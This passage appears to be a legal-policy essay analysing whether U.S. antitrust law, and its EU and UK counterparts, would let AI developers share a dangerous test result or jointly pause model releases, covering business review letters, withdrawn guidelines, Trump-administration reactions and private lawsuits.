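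A and B can't start this process themselves, and it can take months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held its first public meeting on a pandemic agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect that August. That agreement was only a framework, and the first detailed plan under it came in December.

### Cyber threats in 2014 and medical supplies in 2020

The antitrust agencies have twice reassured competitors who needed to cooperate against a common danger. The law firm Pillsbury cites both as examples of the agencies accepting that cooperation can serve the public.

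In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually very technical and quite unlike current or future prices, output or business plans. They relied partly on a business review letter from 2000, in which the Justice Department cleared an electricity research group's plan for energy companies to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. In October 2014, the department also cleared a company called CyberPoint to run a platform where businesses could share data about attacks.

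A's test result fits that reasoning well because it describes what a model did to a network and how to check for the same ability elsewhere. A's intention to hold its model until March does not fit, because it is a business plan about future output, which the agencies contrasted with threat information. The agencies did not withdraw the 2014 statement when they later withdrew the collaboration guidelines, so A's lawyers can still cite it. It is less certain that the statement covers a dangerous ability in A's own model, as opposed to an attack by an outsider, but the argument for sharing is much the same.

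The second precedent shows how fast the agencies can work. On 24 March 2020, they promised to answer requests about pandemic projects that concerned public health and safety within seven days of getting the information they needed. On 4 April, the Justice Department cleared five distributors of medical supplies, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work with FEMA and the health department on bringing in protective equipment. In July, it let six drug companies exchange information about their factories to produce antibody treatments sooner.

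A similar promise for AI would help A get an answer before B releases its model. Suppose A spends the first week repeating its test and then warns B, which it can do without anyone's permission. While B runs the test on its own model, the two companies' lawyers ask the Justice Department about a short joint delay. If the lawyers take a week to write the request and the department takes another week to answer, the answer will come three weeks before B's planned release. If the department takes 60 days, B's model will have been on sale for over a month.

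But the pandemic projects mostly helped companies supply more of something people badly needed, while a pause would reduce supply, at least for a while. The 2020 letter closest to the case of a pause went to the National Pork Producers Council, which wanted to work with the Department of Agriculture on killing hogs humanely after slaughterhouses had closed. Farmers had no way to get those hogs to market, so the plan hardly changed how much pork people could buy. A pause would keep A's and B's models from many customers who would otherwise buy them.

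Government agencies also took part in the 2020 projects and could say what the country needed. CAISI could play a similar role for A and B by confirming the test result and telling the Antitrust Division how long a fix should take. Without CAISI's help, the division's lawyers would have to rely on the two companies to judge a claim about computer intrusion, even though both companies want permission to compete less.

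### Guidelines withdrawn in 2024

For more than 24 years, companies that wanted to work with competitors could consult guidelines the agencies issued in April 2000. The guidelines covered joint ventures, research agreements and information exchanges, and set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally sue, as the law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

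Under the zone for research, the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone if at least three independent competitors outside it could do comparable research and had reason to. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had set up a joint research project, they would have needed three other such developers to qualify. SpaceXAI and Meta might have counted. The third would probably have been Chinese, and the agencies might not have accepted it.

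The zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se, so even the old guidelines would not have protected a simple promise between A and B to stop. The zones would have been more useful for a joint testing project.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them. The FTC voted 3–2 for the withdrawal, with Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, voting against it. The agencies had already withdrawn healthcare statements that included safety zones for some information sharing, according to DLA Piper (2026). After the 2024 withdrawal, they told companies "to review the relevant statutes and caselaw", as quoted in the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), which notes that many companies lack antitrust expertise. Anthropic and Google can hire antitrust lawyers, but a startup with a worrying test result may not be able to.

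On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The topics they raised included algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations, according to Cadwalader, another law firm. The original deadline for comments was 24 April, but some groups filed in May.

Two of those groups discussed AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity in its *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. It wanted competitors to be able to share information and reduce risks before harm occurs. That request fits A's warning very well, and perhaps a joint effort to build safeguards, but it probably does not extend to a pause. The American Action Forum also named AI as a subject the agencies could address, but warned them that overly detailed rules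 might discourage useful collaborations.

Both groups wrote before the Hugging Face break-in and before Amodei proposed a slowdown. By early December, the agencies had given no public sign of new guidelines. They published a draft of the 2000 guidelines six months before the final version, so even a draft published this month might not become final until the summer.

### The Trump administration's answer

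The administration's first responses to Amodei's September essay were hostile. On 13 September, the day after it appeared, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March but still chairs the president's council of science advisers.

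Sacks also wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for the companies "to agree not to build it". Taken literally, this recommends the kind of agreement that Section 1 may forbid. He presumably meant that each company could decide on its own not to build it, and A's lawyers would not treat his post as permission for an agreement with rivals.

Trump rejected the slowdown itself. He told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 14 September he said all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

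Ferguson came closest to answering the legal question. On 15 September, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulation would create "barriers to entry" that protect the companies from challengers, and that an exemption would make this worse. He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

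Ferguson objected to asking for new regulation and an exemption together. A company that asked the FTC only whether it could send a competitor a test result would be asking for neither. His vote to keep the old guidelines also suggests that he may be more open to ordinary guidance than to special treatment for AI companies, though he hasn't said so.

Law360 reported that AI companies took their case to federal regulators as well as Congress. With its "moat-digging" remark about their request, the administration made much the same point as Ferguson did in his comment on barriers to entry.

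At the end of September, Trump got developers to sign the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord also asks each company to set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports, and says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Nothing in the article suggests that signing the accord gives a company antitrust protection. A company hardly needs that protection to hire an auditor, but it would need it to agree with competitors on how to respond to a bad audit. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said there would be no second place in the race with China.

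The administration thus accepts caution by individual companies but opposes slowing the industry as a whole. That position could affect business review letters because the Antitrust Division may not have much independence. By July 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward had taken over direct oversight of the division without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. A letter approving a joint pause would need the support of political appointees whose president has publicly rejected the idea.

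### Collusion and private control

Some people who oppose an antitrust exemption are concerned about the danger. Critics mainly worry that companies would use safety as a cover for collusion and gain too much control over decisions that belong to the public.

To illustrate the first worry, suppose A has spent heavily on a new model that isn't ready, and B is about to take its customers. A finds a somewhat alarming test result and proposes that both wait three months. The danger may be real, but the pause would also give A three more months to finish its model. Even A's executives might not know which reason mattered more to them, and an outsider would find it much harder to tell. Hanley and Rao favor carefully structured safety talks over an exemption until Washington has what they regard as real leadership.

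The second worry is that companies deciding together how fast to develop AI, even if every executive were honest, would also decide which risks count, and the people who would gain or lose from a delay would have no vote. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, raised a related objection to Trump's accord, telling Rugaber and colleagues that Americans needed strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. A government order to pause would address much of the worry about companies deciding for everyone, because voters can at least remove the officials who gave the order.

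Refusing to protect any coordination can also do harm. If antitrust fears stop A and B from agreeing on even a two-week delay, B may release a model it would rather have held back. But this supports protecting particular kinds of cooperation, which an agency can examine one at a time, more than it supports a general exemption.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) took roughly that view and preferred agency guidance. One considered a business review letter well suited to the problem but added, "I only wish I had more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better." Another wanted the agencies to give "prompt (!)" replies. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that developers had already shown that safety was not what drove them. At least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber chose the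 panel and did not publish a count of its views, so this is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

One expert favored guidance partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That helps if the technology changes, but it also means companies can lose guidance they depend on. They had relied on the 2000 guidelines for decades when the agencies withdrew them without replacing them. A developer planning year-long cooperation on safety standards would want protection that is harder to withdraw.

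Guidance is also limited because the agencies can't change antitrust law. If *Professional Engineers* prevents courts from weighing safety against competition, the agencies can't honestly approve a pause in a letter to A and B on the ground that it makes people safer. They would have to find that the pause did little harm to competition or brought some benefit to it. They could clear a narrow release standard on that basis, but probably not a promise to slow the whole industry. Experts who want guidance but no exemption are therefore, in practice, choosing not to protect broad pauses.

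### Who can still sue

Even a favorable letter would leave A and B open to private lawsuits, because the agencies can promise only not to bring cases themselves. Federal antitrust law also lets customers and competitors sue, and courts decide those cases. The subscribers' class action could continue even if the Justice Department announced that it saw nothing wrong with the alleged slowdown.

The Supreme Court dealt with informal government approval in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). Oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Court said that even if officials had "winked at" the programs, this would have given the companies no immunity. AI developers that paused together after a friendly meeting at the White House might likewise have no protection.

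State attorneys general can sue for their residents under federal law and can also use their own antitrust statutes. In 1988, the FTC approved a merger of two supermarket chains with conditions, and California sued the next day to undo it. The Supreme Court held in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that the state could ask a court to break up the merged company. But a federal review can help a defendant. A group of states fought T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint after the Justice Department had settled with the companies. The states lost in 2020, and the judge gave some weight to the federal reviews.

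The two older statutes are stronger because Congress wrote their protections into law. If the companies had only a business review letter, subscribers who lost the hypothetical $60 million in a three-month slowdown could still win $180 million. If the research act covered the agreement, the subscribers could win $60 million plus interest and legal costs. Companies that had followed a Defense Production Act agreement would have a complete defense.

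### Competition law in Europe and the UK

A and B probably also sell their models in Europe, where none of these American protections would help them. EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition and allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Safety arguments may fare better under this test than under the American rule of reason, because a safer product is an improvement that benefits consumers. But the companies would have to prove that they meet all four conditions, and they would struggle to show that a pause in research promotes technical progress.

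The EU has also punished companies for holding back technology. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, and had coordinated the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. A and B could argue that their pause is different because the carmakers, like the companies in the American case about smog devices, held back something that protected the public. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as using a standard filler neck for the tanks. A shared test for network attacks is more like the standard filler neck than the agreement on exhaust.

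The European Commission can send companies an informal guidance letter about a new kind of agreement, and in April 2020 it sent one to makers of generic medicines who wanted to prevent shortages. National courts don't have to follow these letters. Private plaintiffs in Europe can recover their losses but not triple damages.

British competition law uses a similar test, but ministers can also exempt an agreement by order if they find "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the first weeks of the pandemic. Such an order blocks both private and official claims under that law, and a minister can make it within days. If UK AISI confirmed A's test result, the government could in principle use the same power to allow a short pause. However, the order would not affect American law, and the subscribers and most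 of the developers are in the United States.

### What is likeliest to get cover

A technical warning like A's has by far the best chance of approval. The 2014 reasoning already covers most of it, commenters from different camps support such exchanges, and the administration's complaints about cartels and moats hardly apply. The Justice Department could approve a standard warning form with little political risk.

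Joint research into tests and safeguards comes next. The research act protects much of it, and developers can start before the agencies review it. A published release standard has a fair chance of a favorable letter if smaller companies and outside experts can join the body that runs it. The companies would have to show that the standard blocks only models that fail the test, and it would help greatly if CAISI had designed or checked it.

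A joint delay of two particular models is much less likely to get antitrust protection, even with an end date and a confirmed danger. The best legal route would be a Defense Production Act agreement, which the Trump administration would have to sponsor. It might do so after a serious attack on hospitals or the power grid, since a delay would then look like an emergency response. An industry-wide slowdown has almost no chance of approval under Trump, and even with an approval letter, the companies would still be exposed to treble damages.

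Developers would benefit from asking for the easier approvals before anyone has an alarming result. If several of them sent the Justice Department a standard warning form and a shared test in January, and the department kept to its 90-day timeline, they could have an answer by spring. Developer A could then send its warning on the day it confirmed the result, but Developers A and B would still have to decide separately whether to wait.
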